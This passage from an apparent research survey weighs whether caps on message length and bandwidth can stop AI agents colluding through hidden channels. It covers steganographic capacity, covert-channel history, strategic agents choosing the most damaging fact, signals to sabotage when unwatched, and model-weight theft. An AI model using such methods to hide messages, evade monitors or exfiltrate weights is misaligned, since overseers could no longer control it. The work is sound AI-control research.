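A length cap therefore reduces the hidden payload by a larger fraction for a sender with a perfect model of ordinary text than for an imperfect sender, which is limited by the square-root law. Suppose an overseer cuts a pair of agents from 10,000 tokens of traffic to 2,500. If the sender with the perfect model hides 0.1 bits per token, its payload drops from 1,000 bits to 250, a quarter of what it was. The imperfect sender keeps half. If it could safely hide 100 bits before, a tenth as much as the other sender, it can now hide 50, and its payload per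 token has doubled from 0.01 to 0.02 bits. To cut this sender's payload to a quarter, the overseer would have to reduce traffic to 625 tokens.

In *Hiding Information in Noise*, Bash, Goeckel and colleagues (2015) give a version of the square-root law with a logarithmic factor, making the payload proportional to √n log n. The same cut in traffic then leaves about 42% of the payload instead of half, which makes little practical difference. They explain that when the overseer has a complete statistical model of ordinary text, the payload can grow in proportion to length if the sender has the model too, but follows the square-root law if the sender doesn't. A sender that starts without the model may still escape the law by learning from examples, because longer texts give it more data to learn from as well as giving the overseer more evidence.

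Researchers have long disagreed about which case is realistic. Filler, Ker and Fridrich thought perfect concealment would probably never exist for complex media such as photographs, because nobody knows their true distribution. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking the square-root law "with a pinch of salt", since other reasonable models allow payloads proportional to length. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) mentions that a sender with write access to the cover text can also exceed the square-root limit.

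Language-model agents look much more like the dangerous case than photographers do. An agent writes its own cover text, and its network computes the ordinary distribution of that text. The agent may still misjudge what the overseer considers ordinary, for example if the overseer's baseline comes from different tasks, and it may be unable to control its word choices precisely. Even so, an overseer setting a cap should probably assume that the hidden payload is proportional to length. If that assumption is too pessimistic, the square-root law provides an extra margin of safety.

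### How unpredictable model-written text is

The most information a message can hide is its length in tokens multiplied by its entropy per token. The Reddit stories that Zhong and colleagues measured averaged about 3.7 bits per token, but people wrote those stories, and estimates for human text fall when the predicting model has more of the preceding text. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) tested four language models on web pages, encyclopedia articles and poems. With long contexts, the estimate for some of the text was under half a bit per character. One of the models averages 4.79 characters per token on web text, so half a bit per character is about 2.4 bits per token. The estimate for web text was still falling after about 10,000 characters, partly because a growing share of tokens became almost certain. On average, such measurements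 can only overestimate the entropy, since a better predictor would assign the same text a higher probability.

Text written by models is more predictable still. *Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared millions of words of model output with a corpus of American English and found that the models' text had lower entropy than either written or spoken language. *Shorthand for Thought* (2026) measured 22.9 million tokens of step-by-step reasoning by the model QwQ-32B. When a different model predicted the text, the averages ranged from 1.36 bits for tokens that continued a common phrase to 1.98 bits for tokens outside such phrases, and they were lower when QwQ-32B predicted its own text. A monitor that predicts an agent's messages worse than the agent's own model does will therefore overestimate how much they could hide, and it may also miss alterations that a better predictor would notice.

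Training a model to be a helpful assistant seems to account for much of this predictability. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) compared Llama 2 and Llama 3 models before and after such training. They measured the branching factor, the number of equally likely next tokens that would produce the same uncertainty. Its base-2 logarithm is the entropy in bits per token. Training typically reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five, which removes 1 to 2.3 bits per token. The effect could be larger at the start of a response, where in one case the branching factor fell from 12 to 1.2, or from about 3.6 bits per token to 0.26. These figures slightly understate the full entropy because the sampling procedure discarded the least likely tokens.

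Yang and colleagues also found that the branching factor usually fell as a response went on, whatever the task, and that inserting something unexpected could raise it again. So an agent reporting a surprising error may write less predictable text than one reporting routine progress, even if it isn't hiding anything.

Entropy may be falling from one generation of models to the next, since assistant training lowers it and models have received more of that training over time. These measurements can't establish a trend, though, because they cover open models released between 2023 and 2025, on different kinds of text and with different methods. An overseer would do better to measure the team's own messages, which may be much more repetitive than stories or reasoning.

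Free-form text from a trained assistant can be assumed to carry roughly 1 bit per token, a moderate figure, while 0.1 bits per token might describe terse, formulaic notes. The last column of the table converts the lower ceiling into the number of equally likely options a sender could choose from.

| Message length | Ceiling at 1 bit per token | Ceiling at 0.1 bits per token | Options at 0.1 bits per token |
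|---|---|---|---|
| 32 tokens | 32 bits | 3.2 bits | 9 |
| 128 tokens | 128 bits | 12.8 bits | about 7,100 |
| 256 tokens | 256 bits | 25.6 bits | about 51 million |

Choosing one of 100 prices takes about 6.6 bits. At 1 bit per token, a 32-token message can hide 32 bits, nearly five times as many as needed. At 0.1 bits per token, it can hide only 3.2 bits, so the sender would need three such messages. Reasoning traces like those of QwQ-32B can hide up to 2 bits per token, which could double the figures in the middle column.

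### What a length cap guarantees

An overseer who knows the entropy per token of ordinary messages can multiply it by the number of tokens allowed to get an upper limit on the size of a perfectly concealed payload. This limit holds however clever the agents are and whether or not anyone can detect them, but only if someone checks that messages look ordinary. Without that check, a sender can write anything, and the limit for a 32-token message is its raw capacity of about 530 bits.

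Shortening messages can also hurt useful coordination, because the entropy of a message includes its honest content. Suppose a member of the Fermat proof team reports its statement number and status in a free-form note of 32 tokens, at 1 bit per token. The content accounts for at most 7.9 of the 32 bits. The other 24 or so come from the wording, and an honest agent doesn't need them. Cutting the note to 8 tokens would lower the ceiling on hidden information to 8 bits but might leave too little room for the report. A fixed format gives about the same ceiling and keeps the whole report. An agent could then signal only through its choice of content, by misreporting its work or changing what it works on, and the overseer can check a report against the shared record.

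Hidden payloads also add up over many short messages. If each of 1,000 agents has a perfect model of ordinary text and posts one 32-token note at 0.1 bits per token, the team could conceal up to 3,200 bits. Splitting text into short messages that don't continue from earlier ones might even raise the total, because model-written text tends to be less predictable near its beginning.

An overseer's chance of catching an imperfect sender depends on whether it pools evidence across messages. If the messages are independent, their relative entropies add up. With ε = 0.01 per message and no false alarms allowed, an overseer who judges each message separately catches under 0.7% of them, however many there are. Pooling 100 messages raises the limit on the chance of detecting the sender to 50%, and pooling 1,000 raises it to 99.9%. These limits are for the best possible detector, which the overseer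 may not have. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a review of the field, reports that an imperfect sender must keep its total payload over n items proportional to √n or face almost certain detection. This protection requires the overseer to pool the evidence, and Ker noted in 2010 that nobody yet had a good general strategy for doing so. In a large team, the overseer would also have to decide which agents' messages belong together.

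A token count also leaves out when messages arrive. Hopper and colleagues include timing in their definition of a channel and note that the timing of emails alone might carry a hidden message. If an agent's notes are ordinarily equally likely to arrive at any second of a minute, the arrival time has an entropy of 5.9 bits, more than the 3.2 bits in the wording of a 32-token note at the lower rate. The overseer could remove this timing channel by releasing all messages at fixed times, though this would add some delay.

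An overseer can also reduce the entropy it cannot account for without shortening messages. The randomness in a language model's choice of tokens comes from a random seed. Rinberg and colleagues, who study attackers that leak a model's weights through its responses, rerun the model with the same seed and check whether it produces the same tokens. Small numerical differences between runs leave some room for hiding, but on a model with 30 billion parameters the check reduced what an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of the original amount. The check detects tampering with the process that generates the text, but if the model itself has learned to signal to its partners, the rerun will produce the same signal and the message will pass.

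## When a limit on bits also limits harm

Capping the number of bits agents can hide protects people only if fewer bits mean less harm. This is clearly true of some harms, since nobody can copy a large file through a channel that carries a few bits a day. It is much less true of harms that depend on a short message, such as a signal that the overseer has stopped watching, which can take a single bit. Computer security researchers have dealt with this problem for half a century, mostly by limiting how fast hidden channels can carry data, but an argument against using that approach for AI agents was published in June 2026.

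### Lampson's bill

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considers a customer who runs confidential data through someone else's program and wants to keep the data from the program's owner. Even if the computer stops the program from sending its owner files or messages, the owner has to receive a copy of the bill, and the program could encode some of the data in the amount. Lampson thought that restricting the form of bills would reduce this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that stopping it completely would take more drastic measures. A status report from one AI agent to another is much like the bill, because the work requires it and the sender decides what goes into it.

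Lampson's complete remedy is masking, in which the customer determines everything the service puts into a channel. For example, the customer would calculate the bill from published prices, and the service's owner could only accept or refuse it. Masking must also cover covert channels, such as the service's effect on the computer's speed. To mask these, the operating system might have to slow the service down or add spurious activity. Because this could take substantial resources, Lampson suggested limiting the capacity of the covert channels instead if the customer could accept some leakage.

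The same choice arises with the bill. Suppose the customer accepts any of 64 consecutive whole-dollar amounts as plausible because they can't calculate the bill exactly. Each bill can then carry 6 bits. Requiring bills to be multiples of $16 leaves only four of those amounts and reduces the capacity to 2 bits, but it makes the bills somewhat less accurate. Masking would reduce the capacity to zero.

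### Official limits on rates

In 1985 the US Department of Defense put figures on acceptable leakage in its standard for secure computer systems, the Orange Book. Under the standard's *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a rate above 100 bits per second counts as high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. Rates below 1 bit per second are acceptable in most settings. Where possible, a system should be able to audit any channel that might exceed 0.1 bits per second. Slow channels are acceptable because slowing them further often makes the system worse for legitimate users.

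These limits would hardly hinder the colluding sellers from earlier sections. Two sellers could settle on one of 100 prices in about 7 seconds at 1 bit per second, or in 66 seconds at 0.1 bits per second.

A 1993 US government guide to covert channels, one of *The Rainbow Books*, acknowledges that no specific policy justifies the thresholds of 0.1 and 1 bit per second. It recommends analysing the threat in each setting. In one of its examples, a system holds up to 10,000 satellite images of crops, each about 2.1 million bits. A channel carrying 10,000 bits per second would leak about 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection, and anyone who used it for much longer would probably be caught. The guide considers this threat negligible, although the rate is a hundred times what the Orange Book considers high.

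The other system generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for about eight hours. At 0.1 bits per second, a key leaks in under 11 minutes. The guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second, so that leaking a key takes about as long as the key stays in use. The tolerable rates in the two examples differ by a factor of five million, which is a good reason not to look for one safe rate for all AI agents.

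### The small message criterion

Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, made the more basic objection that capacity is a long-run average, so it can be a very poor guide to the danger of a short message. They describe a channel that takes 1 clock tick to carry its first bit, with each further bit taking twice as long as the one before. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate approaches zero as n grows, and the channel's capacity is zero. Yet it carries a 4-bit message in 15 ticks without error. A channel that delivered 100 bits in its first tick and only noise afterwards would also have zero capacity.

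They therefore proposed a small message criterion to supplement capacity. A system's designers would specify what length, transmission time and accuracy they will tolerate in a leaked message. For instance, an overseer might require that two sellers be unable to exchange 6.6 bits within a day. That averages less than 0.00008 bits per second, far below the Orange Book's thresholds. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* (Carrara and Adams, 2016) draws a related distinction between systems that a small, fixed leak can compromise and systems that only a sufficiently high rate of leakage can. The encryption keys fit the first case and the satellite images the second.

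Reducing capacity this far can make a system nearly useless. Moskowitz and Kang analyse a database with 15 users in which an update goes through only if everyone approves it, so one user can signal to another by refusing. Designers can obscure this signal by adding random refusals. Without them, the channel carries 1 bit per attempt. If each user refuses at random 10% of the time, their model gives a capacity of about 0.15 bits, but an honest update then needs 4.9 attempts on average. With 20% refusals, the capacity is 0.03 bits and an honest update needs 28 attempts.

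A better design can avoid some of this loss. Moskowitz and Kang developed a buffer called the pump, which passes messages from a less sensitive part of a system to a more sensitive one. The sender needs confirmation that each message has arrived, but the receiver could leak secrets through the timing of its confirmations. The pump stores each message and confirms it after a random delay based on the receiver's recent average response time. This makes it very difficult to send even a tiny message back quickly, and it slows the system only slightly if both sides work at about the same speed. A gateway between AI agents could do something similar.

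Moskowitz and Kang thought that designers could never completely eliminate covert channels from practical high-security systems. DST Group, Australia's defence research agency, thinks it reasonable to say that eliminating them completely would have significant operational costs. If so, an overseer usually has to judge how much harm the remaining bits could do.

### The strategic confinement argument

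Schroeder de Witt argues that people who infer a limit on harm from a limit on leakage are making a hidden assumption, namely that the sender won't use the remaining capacity for the most damaging fact it knows. An ordinary program has no reason to prefer that fact to any other part of a customer's file, but a strategic agent may. The argument has four premises:

1. Some capacity remains, because the overseer can't remove every channel and keep the system useful. The customer in Lampson's example might be able to check only that a bill is roughly plausible.
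2. The agents are strategic. The sender can reason about what to put in a message, and the receiver can reason about what it means.
3. The agents share enough knowledge to settle which fact a message is about without discussing it. They might rely on Schelling points, which are options that each party picks because it expects the other to pick them.
4. The data contains a fact that is very damaging but takes few bits to state, such as whether a customer is likely to default on a loan, and both agents know that this fact matters.

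If all four hold, the channel only has to carry the answer, which may be a single bit. The limit on leakage still holds, but it doesn't limit the harm. One bit about a coming default could do most of the damage of leaking the customer's whole file, while six random bits from that file would probably be worthless to the owner. A small signal plays the same role here as the mediator's recommendation in a correlated equilibrium.

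Schroeder de Witt accepts that this is, in one sense, only data compression with shared knowledge as the codebook, but argues that the danger comes from agents choosing what to preserve according to the damage it will do. Researchers in quantitative information flow had already measured leaks by their value to an adversary, but in their models the analyst specifies what the adversary wants. Strategic agents may choose their own target using knowledge the overseer lacks.

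Limiting leakage also limits harm if the overseer can establish that the sender is not strategic, that the agents lack the shared knowledge they would need to single out a harmful fact together, or that the remaining capacity is lower than the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

It is hard to show that language-model agents aren't strategic, because nobody can fully specify how they behave. It is even less plausible that copies of one model lack shared knowledge, since they may make the same choices without communicating. An overseer therefore has to rely on limiting capacity. If 5% of customers default, whether one customer will default has an entropy of about 0.29 bits, so the cap would have to be below that.

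A limit just below the entropy isn't enough, though. As with matching coin tosses, fewer bits can still convey a partly reliable answer, and a partly reliable warning of default could be very damaging. Elsewhere in the note, Schroeder de Witt requires that the channel carry almost no information about the harmful fact. This stricter requirement, which amounts to removing the channel, seems right.

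The capacity condition is much easier to meet when the harm requires leaking many bits. Suppose a lender has a million customers, 5% of whom will default. Identifying all the defaulters takes about 286,000 bits. If the agents can leak only 1,000 bits in total, they can reveal the status of about 3,500 customers. Those customers are still harmed, but the cap protects nearly everyone else.

### How much damage a few bits can add

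A limit on leakage does imply one limit on harm, which follows from elementary probability. Let D(k) be the greatest expected damage the agents could do if the receiver gets a k-bit message, and D(0) the greatest they could do with no message. There are 2ᵏ possible messages, and the receiver responds to each with some action. If it took that action in every case, it would do at least as much damage as it does by taking it only when that message arrives, assuming damage is never negative. Each message therefore contributes at most D(0) to the expected damage, and so

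D(k) ≤ 2ᵏ D(0).

Each bit can at most double the expected damage, so a limit on bits is reassuring if the agents can do almost nothing without a message. For example, the chance of guessing a random 64-bit key is 1 in 2⁶⁴, and leaking 10 bits of information about it raises this to at most 1 in 2⁵⁴. The limit is not reassuring for loan defaults, because an owner could do a great deal of damage without any message by treating every customer as a likely defaulter.

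Most owners would not act against every customer, because doing so would hurt them too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that acting against a customer in trouble earns the owner $10,000 and costs the customer $1 million, while acting against a sound customer costs the owner $1,000 and harms nobody else. If 5% of customers are in trouble, acting against every customer loses the owner an average of $450 per customer, so it does nothing. If the service sends one bit per customer, indicating whether that customer is in trouble, the owner can act against only those who are, and the expected harm rises from zero to $50,000 per customer. The owner could have done this much harm without the information, but had no reason to.

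Schroeder de Witt's argument is most persuasive in cases like this one, where a bit of information makes harm worthwhile. An alternative to reducing capacity would be a penalty of more than $10,000 for acting against a customer in trouble, which would make the leak worthless to the owner however many bits got through. Schroeder de Witt similarly expects effective measures to rely more on incentives, and on controlling what is common knowledge among agents, than on better monitoring.

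A signal to act can also carry more than one bit. Suppose an overseer is not watching at one of 100 moments, and an agent has one chance to sabotage its work. If the agent guesses the moment, it goes unseen 1% of the time. If a partner can say "now" at the right moment, it always does. The signal makes success a hundred times as likely because its timing identifies one moment out of 100, which takes 6.6 bits. The silence at the other moments is part of the message. If the overseer instead delivered a single yes-or-no message from the partner before the 100 moments began, that message could at most double the chance of success, to 2%. An overseer worried about signals to act may therefore gain more from controlling when messages arrive than from shortening them.

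### Evidence for the premises

There is little evidence that agents can settle on a damaging fact without discussing it. Schroeder de Witt cites experiments in which language models converge on the same conventions in coordination games, and preliminary work in which their success seems to depend on shared materials, repeated interaction and common knowledge. These results make it plausible, but they concern coordination in general. They don't show whether agents given a tight cap and a confidential file would choose the same fact, or the most harmful one.

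Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested how much a few bits can achieve between models that share a lot of knowledge. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, attempted a problem and then wrote ten yes-or-no questions about its solution. The larger Claude Opus 4.5, which had the correct answer for reference, answered them, and Haiku revised its solution. Among problems that Haiku had originally got wrong and Opus could solve, the revised solutions were correct for 23% to 72% on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones.

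Much of this improvement came from Haiku checking its own work, since the results were often nearly as good when Haiku answered its own questions. Opus's answers added at most about 9 percentage points on any of the eight tests and nothing on three. Sometimes Haiku asked about every step of a wrong approach except the mistaken assumption behind it, so correct answers didn't help. Shared knowledge can make a bit very valuable, but only if the receiver already knows what to ask. For collusion, this means agents have to know in advance which fact matters, and an overseer may be able to prevent that by separating information between them.

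The premise that some capacity remains is better supported, given the history of covert channels. But the agents may not be able to use that capacity reliably against an overseer who alters messages. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that no known method of secret communication has a principled guarantee of withstanding such an overseer, although some tolerate simple kinds of noise.

### Whether capability favours the agents

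Schroeder de Witt also argues that more capable AI will help agents more than overseers. A more capable overseer is better at interpreting messages, probing for hidden channels and reducing capacity. In response, agents can obscure their meaning, authenticate one another so that the overseer can't pose as a partner, and use the remaining bits for whatever matters most. As agents get better at planning, software engineering and understanding other agents, they also get better at coordinating. Developers can't easily withhold these abilities, because the same abilities make the agents useful.

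This argument is only partly convincing because it assumes that the customer can't check the exact bill. A more capable overseer might be able to recalculate the bill, which would restore Lampson's masking and remove the channel without anyone having to understand hidden messages. Rinberg and colleagues' rerun check for model outputs works on this principle. They estimate that for a 1-terabyte model with about 1 terabyte of traffic a day, the check would extend the time needed to steal the weights from about one day to more than 200.

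That result also shows the limits of the overseer's gains. If 0.5% of a terabyte a day can still leak, the channel carries 40 billion bits daily, far more than any colluding pair would need. Recalculation also works only where there is a right answer to compare with. An overseer can rerun a calculation or a test, but two competent agents might write different research plans, and either agent could hide a signal in its choices. For work like that, Schroeder de Witt's claim may well be right, but it rests on reasoning rather than measurement.

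### Harms that need many bits

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and a frontier model's weights can fill hundreds of gigabytes. A 500-gigabyte file contains 4 trillion bits, so copying it at 1 bit per second would take about 127,000 years. At the same rate, a one-bit signal to act would take one second. If a company only needs the theft of the weights to take a year, it can allow about 127,000 bits per second.

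Egress limits cap the total amount of data that can leave a data centre. If the cap is 10 gigabytes, nobody can steal more than that, whatever method they use. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, report that egress limits are part of Anthropic's ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards, a tier of protections in the company's safety policy. The limits are meant to make stealing model weights so slow that the model may no longer be worth having by the time the theft is complete. They aren't designed to stop agents from exchanging short messages.

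A company can tighten an egress limit by compressing the text it sends to users. Rinberg and colleagues compressed chatbot conversations to about 9% of their raw size without losing any text. With that compression, a limit of 127,000 bits per second allows about 85,000 tokens per second instead of roughly 7,600. Thieves can also compress the weights they steal. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate from tests on small models that weights could shrink by a factor of 16 to 100. At the upper end, that would cut the time for a theft from 127,000 years to about 1,270.

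The experiment with yes-or-no questions suggests a stricter design, in which the most capable model only answers such questions and a weaker model writes the replies to users. If the stronger model sent 10 bits for each of a million requests a day, leaking 500 gigabytes would take about 1,100 years. As Rinberg and colleagues note, the design makes sense only if losing the stronger model would be more dangerous than losing the weaker one. It would do little to prevent collusion between the two models, since any of those ten million daily bits could be a signal.

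Proposed limits on the links between computing clusters would instead let a government or another outside party check that a company is using its chips to serve customers and not to train a large new model. In training, many copies of a model have to exchange updates constantly, whereas copies that answer users exchange little data. For a model with 671 billion parameters, Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that training needs about 100 gigabytes per second between groups of chips, 100,000 times the roughly 1 megabyte per second needed to serve users.

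They tested the idea on two machines with two AI chips each. Training produced traffic of 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the machines, while answering text requests averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. Generating images produced peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second, below their proposed limit of 1 megabyte per second. They also tried a training method designed to communicate less, which cut the total data exchanged from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Their monitor still detected this training because it sent data in bursts of 150 megabytes per second or more.

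A hard cap would have hindered that method much less than ordinary training. At 1 megabyte per second, sending 10 terabytes takes about 116 days, and sending 100 gigabytes takes about 28 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that further advances might allow training under the limit. They also note that some kinds of training, such as adjusting only a small fraction of the weights, already need less traffic. In their prototype, the company under inspection also runs the monitoring software, so it could falsify the readings.

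A link of about 8 megabits per second is practically unlimited for agents that communicate in text. It could carry about 480,000 tokens per second, even if every token carried the maximum of 16.6 bits. An overseer who wants to restrict agents' messages would need a separate, far tighter cap.

The table below sorts the harms in this section by how many bits they require. All times assume a rate of 1 bit per second, which is much slower than most real systems but makes the times easy to compare.

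| Harm | Bits required | Time at 1 bit per second | How much a cap helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing whether one customer will default | 1 | 1 second | Very little, unless it closes the channel |
| Agreeing on one of 100 prices | 6.6 | 7 seconds | Very little, if the agents can take their time |
| Leaking a 64-bit encryption key | 64 | About 1 minute | Considerably, if the key expires before it leaks |
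| Identifying the 5% of a million customers who will default | 286,000 | 3.3 days | It limits how many customers the leak exposes |
| Leaking one satellite image | 2.1 million | 24 days | A great deal |
| Stealing 500 gigabytes of weights after 100-fold compression | 40 billion | 1,270 years | A great deal |
| Training a small model with a low-communication method | 800 billion | 25,000 years | A great deal, until better methods need fewer bits |
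| Stealing 500 gigabytes of uncompressed weights | 4 trillion | 127,000 years | A great deal |
| Training the same small model in the ordinary way | 80 trillion | 2.5 million years | A great deal |

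## Experiments on teams with a shared goal

Honest agents may need to communicate more than a tight cap allows. To find out how much they need, researchers give a team a shared goal, limit how much its members can tell one another, and count how often the team succeeds. These experiments measure W(C), the useful work a team does at capacity C. The agents have no reason to collude, so the experiments can't measure how much harm a cap would prevent.

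### What splitting up the facts costs a team

Park and colleagues built TeamGym from contracts, company filings, medical papers and computer code. For each question, they identified a minimal set of facts that together support the right answer, so removing any one leaves the answer unsupported. In the payroll-tax task, George's pay of $5,012 is one such fact.

They then compared three conditions. In the first, a single model receives all the facts. In the second, each member of a team receives one fact, and a coordinator questions one member per round before deciding. In the third, the team is the same, but its members have to find their facts in longer extracts from the source documents.

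Across eight models and 12 collections of documents, the average success rate fell by 22.9 percentage points from the first condition to the second, and by another 19.9 points from the second to the third. Limited bandwidth explains only part of the first drop, which also depended on whom the coordinator asked, what it asked and how well it combined the answers. In one problem, a coordinator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 15 questions and every member returned an empty message, so a looser cap would not have helped. The same model had solved the problem when it held all four facts itself.

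### How long a message has to be

Park and colleagues also varied the message budget on 53 legal problems. Each member read its source material, wrote a private note and composed a message from it. The software cut off any message that exceeded the budget. With GPT-5.5, the success rate rose from 55.3% at 32 tokens to 68.5% at 64 and 78.6% at 128. It was 75.5% at 256 tokens, but chance could easily produce the difference from the rate at 128.

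These averages combine two very different kinds of problem: 24 about contracts and 29 about civil-rights lawsuits. The table separates them and adds results for a weaker model, Qwen3-32B. Each figure is an average over three limits on the length of the private note.

| Message budget | Contracts, GPT-5.5 | Lawsuits, GPT-5.5 | Contracts, Qwen3-32B | Lawsuits, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 tokens | 76.4% | 37.9% | 76.4% | 2.3% |
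| 64 tokens | 72.2% | 65.5% | 76.4% | 2.3% |
| 128 tokens | 77.8% | 79.3% | 86.1% | 3.4% |
| 256 tokens | 79.2% | 72.4% | 76.4% | 2.3% |

Almost all of GPT-5.5's improvement came from the lawsuits. On contracts, it did about as well with 32 tokens as with 256. Qwen3-32B nearly always failed on the lawsuits at every budget, so limited bandwidth was not the cause of its failures.

The 256-token budget can serve as the no-limit baseline, since it cut messages short in fewer than 1% of GPT-5.5's runs. On the lawsuit task, a 64-token budget preserves only about 90% of the baseline success rate, so an overseer who wants to keep at least 95% would have to allow 128 tokens. Even a formulaic message of that length could hide nearly twice the bits that two sellers need to agree on one of 100 prices. A cap on message length that protects useful work on this task therefore leaves ample room for a short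 harmful message.

Limiting how much members could read of one another's messages lowered performance much less. The coordinator's question used up the members' entire 16-token reading allowance, so they learned nothing from one another, though the coordinator could still read everything. GPT-5.5 teams solved 24 of the 29 lawsuit problems with this allowance and 25 with unlimited reading. Three more sets of runs with the 16-token allowance averaged 22, which gives some idea of how much results vary by chance. An overseer might therefore be able to block most communication between members and watch only their links to the coordinator, at least on tasks where members don't need one another's results.

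### Why capable models fail together

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on small mazes. Each model first worked alone, either with the full map or with two partly hidden maps that together showed everything. Then two copies of the model received one partly hidden map each and had to agree on every move. They could talk freely for up to 50 turns. Half the models solved nearly every maze alone with the full map, but almost all of them did significantly worse in pairs.

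The agents often never established what their words referred to. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one agent gave positions as row and column while the other used column and row. The start and the goal each had the same coordinates in either order, which made the misunderstanding hard to notice.

The first message mattered a great deal. OpenAI's o3 typically opened by defining a coordinate system, describing its map and asking for the missing squares. GPT-4.1-mini explained the map's symbols but didn't propose a coordinate system. When these two models worked together, they scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1-mini did. A complete route scores 1, and partial progress earns partial credit. Results also improved substantially when o3 wrote only the opening message and a weaker model then took its place. That message couldn't contain the route, because o3 had seen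 only half the map. Bringing o3 in after two weaker models had been talking for a while helped less.

An overseer who caps every message at the same length may therefore cut short the opening message, which the rest of the conversation depends on. The overseer could avoid this by allowing a longer opening message or by supplying the conventions in advance, for example as a fixed message format.

The order of messages can matter as much as their length. Suppose one agent holds a table of 1,024 yes-or-no entries and another knows which entry they need. If the agent with the table has to speak first, it must send about 1,024 bits to be sure of including the right answer. If the other agent can ask first, the question takes 10 bits and the answer takes one. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* tested tables of 16 and 64 entries with a budget of 64 tokens. Teams that could ask first answered all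 100 questions correctly, while teams that sent the table without knowing the question answered 74 correctly.

A more compact code removed this advantage by fitting the whole table into the budget. With 1,024 entries, however, the reader misread some of the coded tables. It answered 22 of 25 questions correctly, and all 25 only when it had more room to reason. A tight cap can therefore save tokens in the message but require more computation from the reader. A cap on rounds, which would rule out the question, might hurt coordination more.

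### When more text makes a team worse

Longer messages can also reduce success. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, used the same kind of maze to compare several ways of communicating. Agents could send only their preferred move, which takes at most 2 bits, or a probability for each of the four moves. If the agents round to whole percentages, there are 176,851 possible sets of probabilities, so each message carries at most 17.4 bits. In another version, each agent received its partner's full response, including any written reasoning.

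When they exchanged full responses, the two models tested this way, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, solved almost no mazes, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% when it saw the whole maze itself. Both models did better when they exchanged only probabilities that Shi and colleagues had corrected for systematic errors.

A simple case shows why probabilities can be better than bare recommendations. Suppose the chance that "yes" is correct starts at 50%, and three pieces of evidence move it up or down by 20, 15 and 10 points. Two agents hold the facts that determine the directions, and they take turns to speak. If they send only their current best guess, the first piece of evidence determines that guess. The second piece is too weak to reverse it by itself, so the agents keep repeating their first answer and their messages never convey the later evidence. They choose wrongly whenever both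 smaller pieces point the other way, which happens a quarter of the time. If they send probabilities instead, each message preserves the evidence so far, and the last speaker can make the best choice.

This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that, for example, moves rated at 70% turn out to be right 70% of the time. The models' stated probabilities were not calibrated, and for three of the four models tested, exchanging these probabilities worked no better than exchanging moves. Shi and colleagues then trained a correction on 100 other mazes. The correction at least doubled each model's success rate after four rounds.

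But much of that gain may have come from knowledge of the mazes. The correct move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that overrode forecasts favouring up or left worked about as well as the trained correction. The agents that exchanged full responses had no comparable help, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of sending less text.

Agents that share only probabilities can also fail to pass on information the team needs. In another task from *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, one agent knows which connector a customer ordered and another knows which one was delivered. If there are two equally likely types, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance of a match, whichever type it has seen. If one agent instead named its connector, which takes one bit, the other could tell whether the two matched. On a set of 60 such compatibility problems, combining the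 agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers, while passing on the specifications gave 60.

TeamGym provides stronger evidence that extra messages can do harm. On 44 tax problems, Park and colleagues gave all the necessary facts to two members of a larger team. When they also gave the other members documents containing none of those facts, those members wrote about 1,400 tokens per problem in total, compared with about 200 from the two informed members, and the teams succeeded 21.2% of the time. When Park and colleagues deleted the uninformed members' messages, left everything else unchanged and had the model decide again, success rose to 68.9%. They don't know whether the length of the messages or misleading content in them lowered the success rate, but in either case restricting who may speak would have helped.

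That restriction requires someone to know who has the relevant facts. A coordinator that guesses wrong can also lose information. In finance problems where one member held nearly all the facts, coordinators often asked that member about only some of them, and the teams succeeded 37.3% of the time. Replacing the coordinators' questions with "It is your turn to contribute" raised the success rate to 64.1%.

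The best amount of communication may also depend on the model. In a resource-gathering game in *COOP²* (2026), central coordination raised the average score of six GPT-5.4-mini agents from 86.8 to 141.8 but lowered that of three GPT-5.4 agents from 809.0 to 266.8. The stronger agents already had workable plans and lost more by stopping to synchronise. Each setting had only five runs and the teams differed in size, so these numbers are a rough guide at best.

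### How much large teams need to talk

Agents can work well as a team while exchanging few messages. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026), agents rebuilt programs from a working copy and its documentation. A lead agent gave each worker a task and received a report when the worker finished. In the main experiments, agents exchanged no other messages, but teams still outperformed single agents, at three to seven times the cost. However, the workers shared a workspace, and as with Carlini's lock files, a cap on messages would not limit what they could pass through it.

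Most of the benefit came from talking early. Lead agents that used worker agents only to explore and plan, before writing any code themselves, did as well as leads that delegated work throughout, at half the cost. This may suit overseers, who could allow many messages at the start and restrict them afterwards. It won't suit every task, because on a second set of problems, which came with most of the plan, workers were more useful for writing the code.

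Coordination becomes harder as teams grow. *Silo-Bench* (2026) compares teams to a single agent that has all the information. Teams of two lost 15% to 49% of the single agent's success rate, and teams of 50 lost 80% to 100% on the harder tasks. The larger teams also communicated more sparsely, although they needed more contact. Assigning tasks in advance reduces the need for messages. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) found that teams left to organise themselves sent substantially more messages than teams with assigned tasks, and that the number rose with team size.

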